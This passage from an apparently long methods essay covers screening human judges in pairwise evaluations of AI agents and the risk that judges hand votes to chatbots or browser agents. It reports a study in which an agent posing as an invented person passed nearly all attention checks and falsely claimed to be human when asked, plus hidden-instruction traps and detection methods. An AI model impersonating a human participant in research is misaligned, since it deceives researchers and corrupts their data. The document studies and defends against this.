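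The stricter rule is reasonable for a study of what professionals admire, but in a study of what the public prefers it would remove members of the public for having different taste from artists. Ma and colleagues also report that their judges agreed with one another more than the judges of an earlier dataset did, 76.5% against 59.9%. Some of that difference may come from admitting only people who agree with the same 20 artists.

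#### Do gold questions work better than instructions?

Many surveys use a check that tells people which option to click. Liu, Cai and colleagues compared this kind of check with gold questions in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025). They asked 90 people on Prolific to choose the safer of two chatbot responses, nine times each. For 45 people, two of the nine were gold questions that looked like all the others. The other 45 saw the same two questions with an added line telling them which response to select. Everyone knew that a bonus worth half the base payment depended on passing.

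The researchers then measured accuracy on the remaining seven questions, which also had fairly clear answers. People who got both real gold questions right were 92.2% accurate on the rest, and people who missed at least one were 81.1% accurate. With the instructed checks, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. The gap was therefore 11 points for real gold questions and 7 for instructed checks. A larger gap for gold questions makes sense, since a judge can spot an instruction without comparing anything. But with 45 people in each half and seven questions per person, the four-point difference could easily be chance.

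The more useful result may be that judges who missed a real gold question still scored above 80%, when random clicking would score 50%. If each of them was either clicking at random or as good as the judges who passed, only about a quarter were clicking at random. Removing them all would have thrown away mostly good work, which is a strong argument against excluding a judge for one miss.

Liu and colleagues also explain in theory why a few gold questions give a researcher limited control. A judge who knows that a bonus depends on passing will work just hard enough to pass. In their model, the role of luck in who earns the bonus therefore shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of gold questions. It would shrink exponentially if effort stayed fixed. Going from 20 to 100 gold questions reduces the role of luck by a factor of only about 2.8. Liu and colleagues recommend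 using at least a few tens of gold questions, partly because judges can learn to recognise a small set.

That is impossible when a judge sees only ten pairs of videos. A study of agents may have room for only two gold questions per judge, which is too few to sort individuals reliably but enough to measure the group. If 100 judges answer two each, the 200 answers estimate the group's average accuracy to within about four percentage points, and readers can use that estimate to interpret the win rates.

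#### Where the known answers come from

A good gold question must have an unambiguous answer and look like an ordinary question. Liu and colleagues chose theirs with a reward model, a program trained to predict human preferences, by taking the pairs on which it was most confident. They suggest having experts check the model's choices. Without that check, the researcher risks keeping judges because they agree with the model.

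Another method is to take a good output and damage it. Islam and Song (2026), in *PLAYLISTEVAL*, added visual errors of graded severity to answers to questions about long videos, so they knew which of two answers was better and roughly how hard the pair would be. On a sample of 152 pairs, people agreed with the intended answer 93.0% of the time. A judge with 93% accuracy would get ten out of ten less than half the time, so a perfect score is too much to ask even on pairs like these.

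Studies of agents often already have suitable material for screening judges. BASALT's organisers, for instance, had videos of the expert humans and the random agent on the same tasks and seeds as the competitors. A judge who repeatedly prefers the random agent's house to the expert's has misunderstood something or is not paying attention. Such pairs are easy, so they would not show whether the judge can tell two mediocre agents apart.

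### Written reasons

Both running cases asked judges to explain each choice, and both used the explanations to remove bad answers. In BASALT 2022, Milani and colleagues checked the mandatory reasons for duplicates and irrelevant text, and removed 417 of the 3,466 answers (12%). They say the reasons helped substantially with filtering and recommend them for future competitions. In the navigation study, they looked for nonsense, copied text and many typing errors. They paid everyone who finished, at about $15 an hour on average, but left poor responses out of the analysis and gave the bonus only for good ones.

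A written reason is hard to fake by clicking. It also lets researchers find judges who chose the right video for a reason unrelated to the question, which gold questions miss. Reasons take time to write and read, so Zhang and colleagues requested them for only 28% of judgments in the main phase. They removed people who repeatedly gave poor reasons, pasted the same text or appeared to have used AI to write them.

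Screening judges by their written reasons is most likely to exclude good judges who write badly. A rule against typing errors counts against people with dyslexia and people writing in a second language. Community Alignment required reasons in English, even from judges who compared responses in Hindi or Italian, so that the audit team could read them. The researchers accept that their data may not represent people who speak no English. Other judges have no specific reason to give. In the navigation study, some wrote that their choice was "just a feeling", and the researchers put such answers in a category called intuition. A stricter reader might have deleted these answers, but a question about human-likeness is largely meant to elicit an honest impression.

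### Time spent

A judge who answers before seeing the outputs cannot have compared them. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had AI agents train chat models, and conference visitors and people online voted between the models' answers. The researchers counted a vote only if the voter had had time to read both answers. If most votes from one browser failed this test, they dropped all votes from that browser, which also removed any that a hasty voter happened to cast slowly. They also excluded the organisers' votes and removed noisy votes before the analysis.

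In the first round, the rules removed 23% of votes, leaving 1,291 of 1,685. Yet voters passed 100 of the 102 attention checks, in which one answer was off-topic. In the second round, the rules removed only 9% of votes, while failures on the attention checks rose slightly, from 2% to 4%. The rules and the attention checks evidently detect different behaviour. A person who skims everything can still see in a second or two that an answer is off-topic, and so will pass the attention check but fail the reading-time rule.

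Judges can sometimes decide quickly and correctly, as when one agent walks into a wall and stays there. A minimum judging time therefore tends to remove judgments from the most one-sided pairs, which can shrink the measured gap between a good agent and a terrible one. A minimum that grows with the length of the text will also remove more votes on long answers. It helps to base the minimum on what a person must see to judge sensibly. Milani and colleagues found in pilots that navigation clips under ten seconds were too short to judge, which gives some reason to doubt a verdict made after four seconds. A slow answer is weak evidence that the judge paid attention, since a judge can leave the room while a twelve-minute video plays.

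### Why agreement with the majority is a poor test

After collecting the data, a researcher without gold questions can treat the majority's answer as correct and remove judges who often disagree with it. This catches random clickers, but it also removes judges who sincerely hold a minority view.

Judges in the navigation study mentioned both smooth movement and exploring and picking up items as things that look human. Suppose 70% of judges choose agent A because it moves smoothly, and 30% choose agent B because it explores and picks up items. A's win rate is 70%. If the researcher removes everyone who disagrees with the majority on most pairs, A's win rate rises to 100% and the remaining judges agree perfectly. The study now looks more reliable, but it no longer shows that people mean two different things by "human".

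Disagreement of this sort is common. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries about responses to everyday chatbot requests and found large differences in preferred values within every country. A majority rule would have removed the differences they set out to measure.

A milder version does less damage. *AAAWorld* asked for scores from 0 to 100 instead of pairwise choices, and used a statistical model to predict each score from the game version, the round of testing and how harsh or lenient the rater usually was. It removed scores more than about 31 points from the prediction, which eliminated 342 of 12,136 scores (2.8%) and moved the average by only 0.06 points. Because the model accounts for each rater's usual harshness, this method does not remove scores just because a rater is consistently harsh, but it could still remove a sincere score from the one person who loved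 a game that everyone else disliked.

Researchers can also apply the rule to pairs instead of judges. Ma and colleagues trained their image-scoring model only on pairs where confidence in the judges' agreement exceeded 95%. This is reasonable for training, where doubtful labels may do harm, but in a comparison of agents it would remove the close contests and make the better agent look more dominant than it is.

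### Fixing the rules before seeing the results

Even a sensible rule for excluding judges can bias a study if the researcher chooses it after seeing which agent won. Suppose 20 judges compare agents A and B once each, and 13 choose A. The p-value is 0.26, so chance could easily explain the result. The researcher then rereads the judges' written reasons, decides that four of those who chose B were careless, and removes them. Of the 16 judges left, 13 chose A, and the p-value is now 0.02.

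This can happen even when the researcher is honest. People read an explanation more critically when they disagree with its conclusion, so "B moved better" looks lazier to someone who expected A to win. Researchers have the same discretion when they set cut-offs for time and failed checks, since they can usually justify either five seconds or ten.

The remedy is to write the rules down before collecting any judgments, ideally in a dated public preregistration. The document should state how many failed checks lead to removal, whether removal covers all of a judge's work or one answer, what the minimum time is, and what makes a written reason unacceptable. It should also define any category such as "noisy votes". No definition will cover every strange answer, so somebody will still have to use judgment about reasons, and that person should not know which agent appeared in which video. BASALT's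 rule about duplicates and irrelevant text is fairly easy to apply in this way, while "low quality" alone would leave far more to that person's discretion.

Researchers should then report the results both with and without the exclusions. If A wins either way, the screening rules matter little to the conclusion, but if A wins only after exclusions, readers should know that the conclusion depends on those rules. Researchers should also report how the removed judgments split between the agents, because random clicks should favour each about equally. In the example above, all four removed judges had chosen B. Four random clickers would all pick the same agent one time in eight, so this proves nothing by itself, but forty removed judgments that all favoured B would show that the rule was removing real preferences for B.

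Readers can calculate limits on the effect of exclusions even when a study reports only the totals. BASALT removed 12% of its answers. If 12% of the judgments about one agent were removed and it won 60% of the rest, its win rate before the exclusions would have been between 53% and 65%. A shift of that size could reorder teams in the middle of the table, where several were nearly tied.

*AAAWorld* shows how much excluding some judges can change a result. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra revised its games over several rounds, guided either by players' comments or by an automatic test report. Players rated the final games made with players' comments 8.92 points higher in one coding tool and 7.89 points higher in another. But 159 of the 420 ratings of those games came from people who had given earlier feedback on the same task and may have been pleased to see their suggestions adopted. Attention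 checks would not have removed these people, because they had not been careless. When the team left them out of both groups, the leads fell to 3.67 and 5.01 points.

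## Judges who hand the work to an AI

Since language models can pass attention checks, screening can miss a judge who lets an AI answer. Some judges use a chatbot for part of the work. Others could leave all of it to a browser agent, an AI system that can open a study in a web browser, read the instructions, click and type. The effect on the study depends on which part of the work the judge hands over.

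### Which kinds of help change the vote

A judge might watch two Minecraft videos, decide that the left player built the better house, and ask a chatbot to correct the grammar of the written reason. This doesn't change the win rate, because the judge still made the choice. The researcher loses the judge's own wording, but people writing in a second language have a legitimate reason to want this help.

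If the judge instead shows both outputs to a chatbot and clicks whichever it recommends, or has a browser agent do the whole task, the vote records the AI's preference rather than the judge's. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (2026) makes a similar distinction between AI help that shapes the response itself and help that shapes only how a person expresses it.

Asking a model for a second opinion can change the vote too. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 people label excerpts from community conversations by theme. Without help, the majority of five people applied only 40% of the labels GPT-4 proposed for an excerpt. When people saw GPT-4's suggestions first, the majority applied 81% to 87% of them, even in a version that disclosed they came from AI. GPT-4's score against the human labels rose from 0.47 to 0.79,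 where 1 is perfect.

People who saw suggestions worked no faster and failed comprehension questions about as often as those who didn't, so neither timing nor those questions would have revealed the suggestions' influence. Because the researchers supplied the suggestions, the experiment does not measure how often judges seek them out on their own.

A judge can also click at random and have a chatbot write a plausible reason for the choice. BASALT's organisers used written reasons to filter out bad answers in 2022, when few workers had a chatbot to write the reasons for them. The same filter would probably catch fewer careless judges today.

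### How often survey participants use AI

In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) tried to measure how often paid participants use AI and what discourages them from using it. In July and August 2025, they recruited 250 adults in the United States, all with approval rates above 98%, for a survey about drones and privacy. The survey had multiple-choice and open questions, and its web page recorded keystrokes, copying and pasting, mouse clicks and switches to other browser tabs.

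About 31% of participants copied or pasted something when the page allowed it, so doing so once was weak evidence of AI use. Xu and Malkin therefore counted participants as AI users if they copied survey text and pasted in longer passages from elsewhere, pasted something into every open question, or admitted to using AI. The pasting rules don't work when the page blocks pasting, so for that group they examined each response by hand.

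| Version of the survey | Platform | People | Suspected of using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | Prolific | 50 | 8% |
| 10 minutes | Prolific | 50 | 2% |
| 5 minutes, with a request not to use AI | Prolific | 50 | 0% |
| 5 minutes | Mechanical Turk | 49 | 83.7% |
| 5 minutes, with copying and pasting blocked | Mechanical Turk | 51 | at least 27.5% |

The gap between the platforms is far too large to be due to chance. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants in the ordinary version also had closely related internet addresses, which may mean that some of them were working together. No Prolific participants had closely related addresses. Now that Mechanical Turk has closed, the Prolific figure of 8% matters more, but it represents only four of 50 people, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 19%.

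The effect of asking people not to use AI is just as uncertain. The number of people suspected of using it fell from four in 50 to none. That difference alone would give a p-value of about 0.12, but Xu and Malkin report 0.97 because they adjusted for their many comparisons. With groups this small, the result could not have been significant even if the request had stopped everyone.

Blocking paste on Mechanical Turk seems to have replaced some AI answers with bad human ones. In the group with paste blocked, 29.4% of participants gave low-quality answers, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policy. In the same group, 13.7% sent no keystroke data, which suggests they had switched off the page's controls. The apparent fall in AI use from 83.7% to 27.5% is also hard to interpret, because blocking paste removed the main evidence of AI use.

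Nobody knows which answers an AI wrote, so these percentages don't measure the rate of AI use. The rules could flag a careful person who drafts answers in a word processor and miss someone who uses a chatbot without pasting. When two researchers judged the answers by reading them, they rated 11 of the people flagged by the rules as genuine and suspected six others.

On a multiple-choice comprehension check, only 67.4% of the suspected AI users answered correctly, against 90.9% of everyone else. Current chatbots all answered it correctly, so the suspected users should have done better than the others if they had asked a chatbot about every question. Xu and Malkin think some of them used AI for the writing and clicked carelessly through the rest. In a pairwise study, a judge who did this would add random votes rather than an AI's votes.

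### Browser agents: what they can do and how often people use them

Xu and Malkin believe that none of their participants used a browser agent, because these were not yet widely available. In February 2026 they ran 270 trials with three commercial agents. Google's Gemini refused to take the survey in all 90 of its trials. Anthropic's Claude completed the ordinary version in 17 of 30 trials, and Perplexity's agent did so in 21 of 30. In the version with a request for human answers only, Claude completed no surveys and Perplexity's agent completed seven. In 61 of the 63 completed surveys, the agent reported AI help when asked.

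This is reassuring about people who casually hand a survey to a commercial product, but less so about someone who builds an agent for the purpose. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes such an agent, which answers as an invented person with an age, an income and a level of education. It ran on OpenAI's o4-mini, now an old model. Westwood gave it 20 attention checks 300 times each, and it made 10 errors in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. When asked to type 17 if it was human or the first digits of pi if it was a language model, it typed 17 every time.

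Westwood's agent could also process video, by taking a still image every three seconds and having a model describe each one. A twelve-second navigation clip would become about four descriptions, which would miss most sudden camera swings. Such an agent could answer every question about which video looks more human, but on poor evidence. Westwood's agent was also good at guessing what researchers wanted to find. In a repeat of a political science experiment about military strikes, it identified the purpose of the study in 85% to 96% of trials, depending on the version. If a pairwise study reveals which agent the researchers built, an AI judge might favour that one.

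In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that showing that agents can complete surveys does not show that they are doing so. They distinguish between people who use a language model for help, agents that complete a survey after a person gives them the link, and agents that operate inside a participant panel without human involvement. Westwood demonstrated only the second. To work alone on a platform such as Prolific, an agent would also have to establish a credible account and get past the platform's checks on identity, devices and unusual patterns of answers. Rothschild and colleagues add that Westwood has not released the code, so nobody else can test the result.

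Two of the reply's five authors have ties to Prolific. Gordon works there, and Rothschild used to advise the company. They disclose both ties, and also that the journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply in May 2026.

Their main point is still correct, and Westwood concedes that there is no precise measure of the problem. But identity checks protect less well against an ordinary panel member who opens a study and then starts a browser agent. That person has a real name and an honest work history, so the platform has to detect the change in behaviour during the study.

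The available evidence suggests that judges rarely handed the work to an AI until recently. Retraction Watch reports that in the Prolific-funded comparison of platforms, fewer than 1% of responses outside Mechanical Turk looked like the work of an AI, compared with about 16% on Mechanical Turk.

Language models that help people write are a more familiar problem. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers about crowdsourced data. Of the 100 who had crowdsourced free text, 44 had seen answers they believed an AI wrote. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, perhaps because they had run more studies or knew better what to look for. These are shares of researchers, so they don't show how many workers use AI. Nine of the 155 said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of this survey.

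### Nobody has measured delegation in pairwise votes

All of these figures come from surveys and written answers. Nobody appears to have directly measured how often judges let a model choose between two outputs. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) comes closer to this kind of work. It reports that contractors paid to help improve OpenAI's models lost their jobs for using AI, but gives no rate.

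*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) tests ways of catching workers who copy a model's answers. It uses 10,461 pairwise comparisons of chatbot answers by people from Prolific, but replaces some of those people with simulated cheaters. It therefore shows how detectable such cheating might be, but doesn't measure how common it is.

Crowd workers may use AI less often for voting than for writing. Clicking "left" without looking is faster than asking a chatbot, and a lazy judge gains nothing from a better answer unless the study checks for it. Video is also awkward to give to a chatbot, while written reports and code are easy to paste. The risk is probably greatest when the outputs are text, the comparison is tedious, and the judge's pay depends on passing gold questions. Browser agents make delegation more attractive, because starting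 one takes less effort than clicking through the whole study at random.

### What delegation does to a win rate

Random clicks pull a win rate towards 50%, but delegated votes pull it towards whatever the model prefers. Suppose a share *d* of judgments comes from judges who delegate, and the model chooses agent A in a share *m* of them. If A's win rate among attentive judges is *w*, the observed win rate is

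(1 − *d*) × *w* + *d* × *m*.

Suppose A's true win rate is 65%. If 20% of judgments are random clicks, which pick A half the time (*m* = 50%), the observed rate is 0.8 × 65% + 0.2 × 50%, or 62%, which understates A's lead. If the same 20% come from a model that picks A 80% of the time, the observed rate is 0.8 × 65% + 0.2 × 80%, or 68%, which overstates it.

Delegation changes A's win rate by *d* × (*m* − *w*), where *d* is the share of votes the model supplies, *m* is how often the model picks A, and *w* is how often people do. The error is zero when the model and people pick A equally often, and it grows as their rates diverge. If people have no preference between A and B, a model that supplies 20% of the votes and picks A 80% of the time raises A's win rate to 56%. With 400 judgments, that result has a p-value of about 0.02, so a researcher would probably declare A the winner. If people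 prefer A 55% of the time and the model, still supplying 20% of the votes, picks B 80% of the time, A's observed win rate is 48% and B appears to be ahead.

Collecting more judgments makes this worse, because the p-value shrinks while the error stays the same size. Agreement between judges can't be used to detect the error either, because judges who consult the same model will tend to agree with each other. For example, in Schroeder and colleagues' study, the share of GPT-4's suggested labels that all five people applied rose from 8% without suggestions to 38% when the page highlighted them in advance.

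Attention checks can raise the share of votes delegated to an AI. In a hypothetical group of 100 judges, 60 are attentive, 20 click at random and 20 delegate to an AI that never fails a check. Each check has two options, so random clickers pass it half the time, while attentive judges pass it 95% of the time. After two checks, about 54 attentive judges, five random clickers and all 20 delegators remain, which raises the delegators' share from 20% to 25%. After five checks it is about 30%. The checks are useful for removing random clickers, but they leave the data more biased towards the AI's choices.

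A researcher who cannot detect delegation can still calculate how much of it would be needed to produce the observed lead. In the worst case, every delegated vote goes to the leading agent. Delegation could then account for the whole lead if the share of delegated votes is at least twice the difference between the win rate and 50%. Between evenly matched agents, 10% delegation could therefore produce a win rate of 55%, and 40% could produce a win rate of 70%. If the true share is 8%, the figure for suspected AI use in Xu and Malkin's ordinary Prolific survey, an observed win rate of 55% means that at least 51% of the other judgments favoured the leading agent, but a win rate of 53% could be due entirely to delegation. This calculation does not include the usual uncertainty from a limited number of judgments.

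### Defences and what they cost honest judges

The easiest defence is to ask judges not to use AI, then ask at the end whether they did, promising that the answer will not affect their pay. Xu and Malkin recommend both, partly because the commercial browser agents tended to refuse or to identify themselves. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* describes earlier experiments on summarising text, in which requests and technical hurdles reduced AI use but left it common. Self-reports alone catch few people. None of the 150 Prolific participants in Xu and Malkin's survey admitted to using AI, not even those whose pasting had raised suspicion.

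Warnings against using AI can also backfire. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025) point out in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* that participants who believe everyone else is cheating may put in less effort themselves. One short, polite request seems better than a long, threatening warning.

Recording keystrokes and pastes helps when judges write reasons, but it also records words they type and then delete, so the consent form has to mention it. Honest people who write elsewhere first, or paste in a translation, can look like cheats. Blocking paste inconveniences the same people, and Xu and Malkin advise against it. When judges only click, there is little to record beyond mouse movements and whether both videos played. Spoken reasons are harder to automate, but a voice recording is more personal than a typed sentence.

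Rilla and colleagues ran a pilot on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted on a page with an open question. In the main study, they blocked pasting, added tests for bots and included an instruction that software could read but people could not see. Only 4.7% of participants then tried to copy or paste, and 1.6% followed the hidden instruction. A few people who passed every check still submitted identical nonsense.

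Defences against browser agents can exclude far more people than agents. *Authenticity checks* (Gordon, 2026) reports how several methods performed in Prolific's own trial with 125 people and five AI agents that each took the survey 25 times. The table applies those results to an imagined study of 1,000 judges, 10 of them agents.

| Method | Agents caught in the trial | People wrongly caught in the trial | Expected result among 1,000 judges |
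|---|---|---|---|
| Visual illusions | 100% | 29% | 10 agents, 287 people |
| Google's reCAPTCHA score | 96% | 7% | 10 agents, 69 people |
| Mouse movements | 94% | 4% | 9 agents, 40 people |
| Ordinary attention checks | 32% | 14% | 3 agents, 139 people |

Even the mouse test, which is about 95% accurate, would wrongly flag four people for every agent it caught. When agents are rare, most of the judges flagged by a fairly good test are human. The agents in this trial failed attention checks about a third of the time, which also differs from Westwood's results. Gordon says these failures came mainly from Prolific's custom-built agent, which suggests that performance depends a good deal on how an agent is set up.

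Prolific's own tool scored perfectly in this trial, but the trial included only about 125 people, so the result is still consistent with wrongly flagging up to 2.4% of honest judges, or 24 people in a study of 1,000.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues propose a method that suits pairwise votes better, because it needs no text. The researcher has a language model answer the same questions, then looks at pairs on which the model gave the same answer. Among these, two attentive judges should give the same answer more often when they judge the same pair than when they judge different pairs, because they notice things that the model's answer doesn't capture. Judges who copy the model show much less of this extra agreement. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the method scored 0.85 at separating real workers from simulated cheaters, and the best older method scored 0.70.

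Excluding individual judges on this basis would be risky. Some real workers scored below the average cheater, and an honest judge whose taste closely matches the model's would also score badly. The workers in that dataset answered about 180 questions each, far more than a judge who compares ten pairs of videos would. The method may be more useful as a warning about the whole dataset.

Watching judges work is a stronger defence. Researchers can bring them into a laboratory, supervise them on a video call or ask them to record their screens. Xu and Malkin describe screen recording as a last resort because it intrudes on privacy, and some honest judges will decline. Watching judges makes more sense for a few dozen experts than for hundreds of people who each work for 15 minutes.

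A suspicion of AI use is weak grounds for punishing a judge, whatever method raised it. Among the 44 researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey who had seen AI-written answers, 17 had rejected submissions, 17 had blocked workers and seven had withheld payment. The signs of AI use they relied on most were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast work. But fluent writers can sound like an AI without using one, and people who use AI may be slower than those who don't. In Xu and Malkin's study, suspected AI users took a median of about ten minutes and the others about six, although that difference could be chance.

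As with failed attention checks, it is safer to pay these judges but leave out their votes. Twelve of the 44 researchers instead labeled suspicious answers and kept them in the dataset.

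## Building the pair and asking the question

An honest and attentive judge can still give a misleading answer. The videos may reveal which one shows a person, or the judge may answer a different question from the one the researcher meant to ask. Screening doesn't catch these faults, because they affect good judges as much as bad ones.

### Choosing the attempts

The navigation agents chose their moves partly at random, so their attempts differed from one run to the next. Milani and colleagues ran the most recently saved version of each agent 100 times, then drew recordings at random, each with an equal chance of selection. A team that picks recordings by hand shows its agent's better attempts.

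Random selection should include failures. If an agent gets stuck in one attempt out of five, about a fifth of its clips should show it stuck. Dropping unfinished attempts would favour the less reliable agent. Milani and colleagues left out recordings that were too long or shorter than ten seconds. The shortest recordings were probably trips to nearby targets, so the results provide less evidence about those trips, but the rule did not obviously favour either side.

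Researchers also have to sample the human players. Devlin and colleagues recorded seven players, used the recordings of four to train their automatic judge, and kept 40 recordings by the other three for comparison with agents. Milani and colleagues drew their human clips from a published set of 40, apparently the same ones. If so, an agent that passed their test was hard to distinguish from only three players, all of whom knew the map well. To draw conclusions about players in general, researchers need recordings of more people, including some who know the map less well and get lost.

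### Matching the two attempts

In the navigation game, the target appears in one of 16 places. If one video shows a straight run and the other a winding climb, the judge may compare the routes rather than the agents. Milani and colleagues therefore paired videos with the same target location. BASALT's fixed Minecraft worlds served the same purpose.

*PADMÉ* (Chang, Mao and Qi, 2026) matched customer-service conversations instead of videos. The pairs were used to test AI systems that score customer-service agents, so one agent in each pair had to do better than the other. Both agents ran on the same language model, had the same task, and dealt with the same simulated customer. They differed only in a hidden instruction to behave well, acceptably or badly on one quality, such as friendliness. The conversations still diverged by chance, as they would with two real customers.

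The conditions for people and agents should match, except where matching would hide the behaviour being studied. Devlin and colleagues disabled attacks and special abilities for people as well as agents, since a sudden attack would have identified the person at once. But they let people turn freely with a mouse, while their agents could turn only by 30, 45 or 90 degrees. That was right, because abrupt turning is part of how those agents move, and restricting people in the same way would have made the agents look more human without improving them.

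The navigation study matched each of the three agents with human videos that had the same targets, so each agent was compared with a different set of human clips. Some of the new agent's advantage over the two older ones could therefore come from differences between the human clips. With only six clips, one clumsy player could affect the result. Choosing the targets first and recording every person and agent on all of them avoids this problem. BASALT did roughly this with its fixed worlds.

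The study also did not match clip lengths. Videos of one older agent averaged 8.3 seconds, and videos of the other averaged 15.3 seconds. Judges felt less sure about the agent with shorter clips, and Milani and colleagues suspect that they had too little time to assess it. The ten-second minimum should have prevented this, but the researchers applied it before editing and then cut the clips. It would make more sense to apply the minimum to the edited video that judges see.

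### Editing out what gives the answer away

Devlin and colleagues edited their recordings according to three written rules, which Milani and colleagues reused. They masked a name tag that identified the computer. They started every video when the character landed on the main map, so that judges would assess movement on the ground rather than the flight from the starting island. They also cut the last one to three seconds from the human videos.

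This last cut mattered most because the human players had to stop the recording by hand, so their characters stood still for a moment at the end. A judge who noticed this could have picked the human in every pair without looking at the navigation. The results would then have wrongly suggested that judges can easily recognise an agent's movement.

Editing only one side's videos can leave a new clue. If the human clips now break off in mid-stride while the agents' clips end at the target, a judge can learn that pattern too. A researcher can check for this by showing a few people only the last two seconds of each video and asking which shows a person. If they do clearly better than chance, the endings probably still contain a clue. The same test works for opening frames. Milani and colleagues also checked that changes in light affected all the videos similarly, and put the same research watermark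 on each.

Whether to trim the end of a recording depends on whether the ending is part of the task or an artifact of the recording process. In BASALT, trimming would have been a mistake because the agent had to decide when it was finished, and in the waterfall task the last view before it stopped was the scenic picture.

Text also needs editing, because a log may contain the model's name and a finished report may carry its maker's signature. Chang and colleagues withheld the hidden instructions and the intended quality levels from their human judges. BASALT identified the players to its judges only as "left player" and "right player", terms that apply to both people and agents.

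### Placing the videos and withholding the answer

Milani and colleagues randomised which side the human video appeared on, so that a habit of clicking left wouldn't consistently favour the human or the agent. They also gave each judge the six pairs in a different random order, so that tiredness by the sixth pair wouldn't always affect the same comparison.

Random placement can come out lopsided in a small study. If software randomizes the sides once for each of six pairs and shows every judge the same layout, there is a 22% chance that the human will be on the same side in at least five of them. Randomizing again for each judge evens this out. The researcher should also count the placements afterwards, since a programming error can break the randomization. Chang and colleagues did this for their 1,000 pairs and found that the conversation intended to be better came second 511 times, about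 what chance would give.

The judges in the navigation study never learned which videos showed a person, even at the end. A judge who found out after the first pair that the jerky character was the agent would look for jerkiness in the other five pairs. The result would then depend partly on what judges learned from the first pair.

### Showing the product, the whole attempt or a summary

What the judge needs to see depends on the question. Bai and colleagues had people play the finished browser games, which makes sense for finding out which game is better. But judges would need to look at the trajectory to tell whether the coding agent worked sensibly or stumbled on a good result after many wasteful attempts.

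The finished product can also be hard to see. A video of an agent building a house may never show the back wall, so BASALT's task description told agents to give a short tour by turning slowly until all the walls and the roof were visible. Showing the house was therefore part of the task, and an agent could build a good house but lose because it showed it badly.

Chang and colleagues showed each judge two complete conversations, including the agent's use of software tools, along with a list of the available tools and the company's policy. In the telecom tasks, the policy was 3,715 words long, which takes about 15 minutes to read. The six judges were colleagues of the researchers and had experience with language-model agents. An ordinary crowd worker seems unlikely to read all of this material for a few dollars.

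Even these judges often disagreed, with a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.35 across 150 pairs. The majority picked the agent with the better instruction in 90% of the friendliness pairs, but in only 68% of the pairs about whether the customer's problem was solved and 62% of those about clear communication. Some of the misses are probably not the judges' fault, because an agent told to be unclear may still explain itself well. Friendliness may also be easier to judge than whether the problem was solved, because it shows in almost every line, while a judge has to check a solution against the policy. That doesn't explain the low figure for clarity, which a judge can assess without knowing the policy.

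Judges may not watch a whole attempt even when all of it is on the page. In BASALT 2022, agents had up to three minutes to find a cave and up to twelve to build a house. Milani and colleagues report that judges spent an average of 5.0 minutes on a cave comparison and 6.3 minutes on a house comparison. The time limit for houses was four times as long, but judges took only about 25% longer to compare them. Some agents may have stopped early, but for any pair that ran the full twelve minutes, the average judge must have skipped ahead or played the videos faster. A judge who skips ahead will see the finished house but could miss the agent knocking down a neighbour's wall.

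A summary saves time, but it limits what the judge can notice. For one of their automatic judges, Devlin and colleagues reduced each navigation video to a single picture of the path seen from above. That program identified the human in 58% of pairs, against 85% for programs that received the character's position at each step. People might do better or worse with such a picture, but it would hide the character's speed and the camera's swing. In the navigation study, smoothness of movement made up about 40% of the features that judges mentioned when explaining why a video looked human. A summary that removed it would have changed the result, and speeding up the video could also do so.

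Judges could also interact with the agent instead of watching it, for example by blocking its path to see whether it reacts like a person. Milani and colleagues barred phones and tablets and let judges pause, rewind and replay, but not intervene. They note that in earlier studies where people played alongside the agents they were judging, some concentrated on the game and others on the judging, which made the results unreliable. Live interaction also means that two judges of the same agent see different attempts.

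### Wording the question

Devlin and colleagues asked which video was more likely to be human, while Milani and colleagues asked which one "navigates more like a human would in the real world". The two questions can have opposite answers. One judge marked down a character for jumping from a height that would badly injure a real person. Another thought that briefly bumping into a wall looked human, because players get distracted and look away. Other judges mentioned strafing, or moving sideways, which players do constantly and pedestrians almost never do.

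Milani and colleagues classified 53 of the written reasons to find out how judges had read the question. Eleven referred to how people play video games, a reading the researchers had tried to avoid, and only two clearly referred to how people move in real life. The other 40 were unclear. The two researchers who classified the reasons agreed almost completely, so those 40 really were ambiguous. The judges who wrote them may have split between the two readings in any proportion.

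Milani and colleagues suspect that they caused this by first asking judges how familiar they were with video games. That is plausible, but the main instructions probably contributed too. Judges read there that the study was a survey on navigation in video games and that they should assume the human was a competent player who knew the map, so it was natural for them to picture somebody at a keyboard.

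The results also suggest that the new wording changed little. In 2021, judges picked the human over the two older agents in an average of 84% and 77% of pairs. With the new question, the median judge picked the human in 83% of pairs against each agent. This is weak evidence because the judges and some of the videos were different, but it is consistent with most people reading both questions as "Which one is the player?"

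Mixed readings are a particular problem in a study that treats 50% as success, because opposite preferences can cancel out. Suppose half the judges imagine a player and pick the human video 70% of the time. The other half imagine a pedestrian and pick it only 30% of the time, because the human player kept jumping off ledges. Overall, judges pick the human video in 50% of pairs, so the agent passes even though neither group was guessing. There is no evidence that this happened in the navigation study, but the win rate alone would look the same if it had.

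Milani and colleagues propose either asking both questions, so that the contrast shows judges what each one means, or describing the situation that judges should imagine. The second seems safer, because a judge's answer to one question could influence the answer to the other. Researchers could also measure how much the wording matters by giving each version to a random half of the judges. Whatever the wording, they can easily ask judges at the end whether they were picturing a person walking or a person playing.

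Chang and colleagues defined each quality and told judges what to ignore. For friendliness, judges were to consider the agent's manner and ignore whether it solved the problem. The definition of solving the problem stated that a clear, explained refusal counted as a success if the customer wanted something the policy forbade. Without that sentence, some judges would reasonably have rewarded the agent that broke the rules.

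### Asking one question or several

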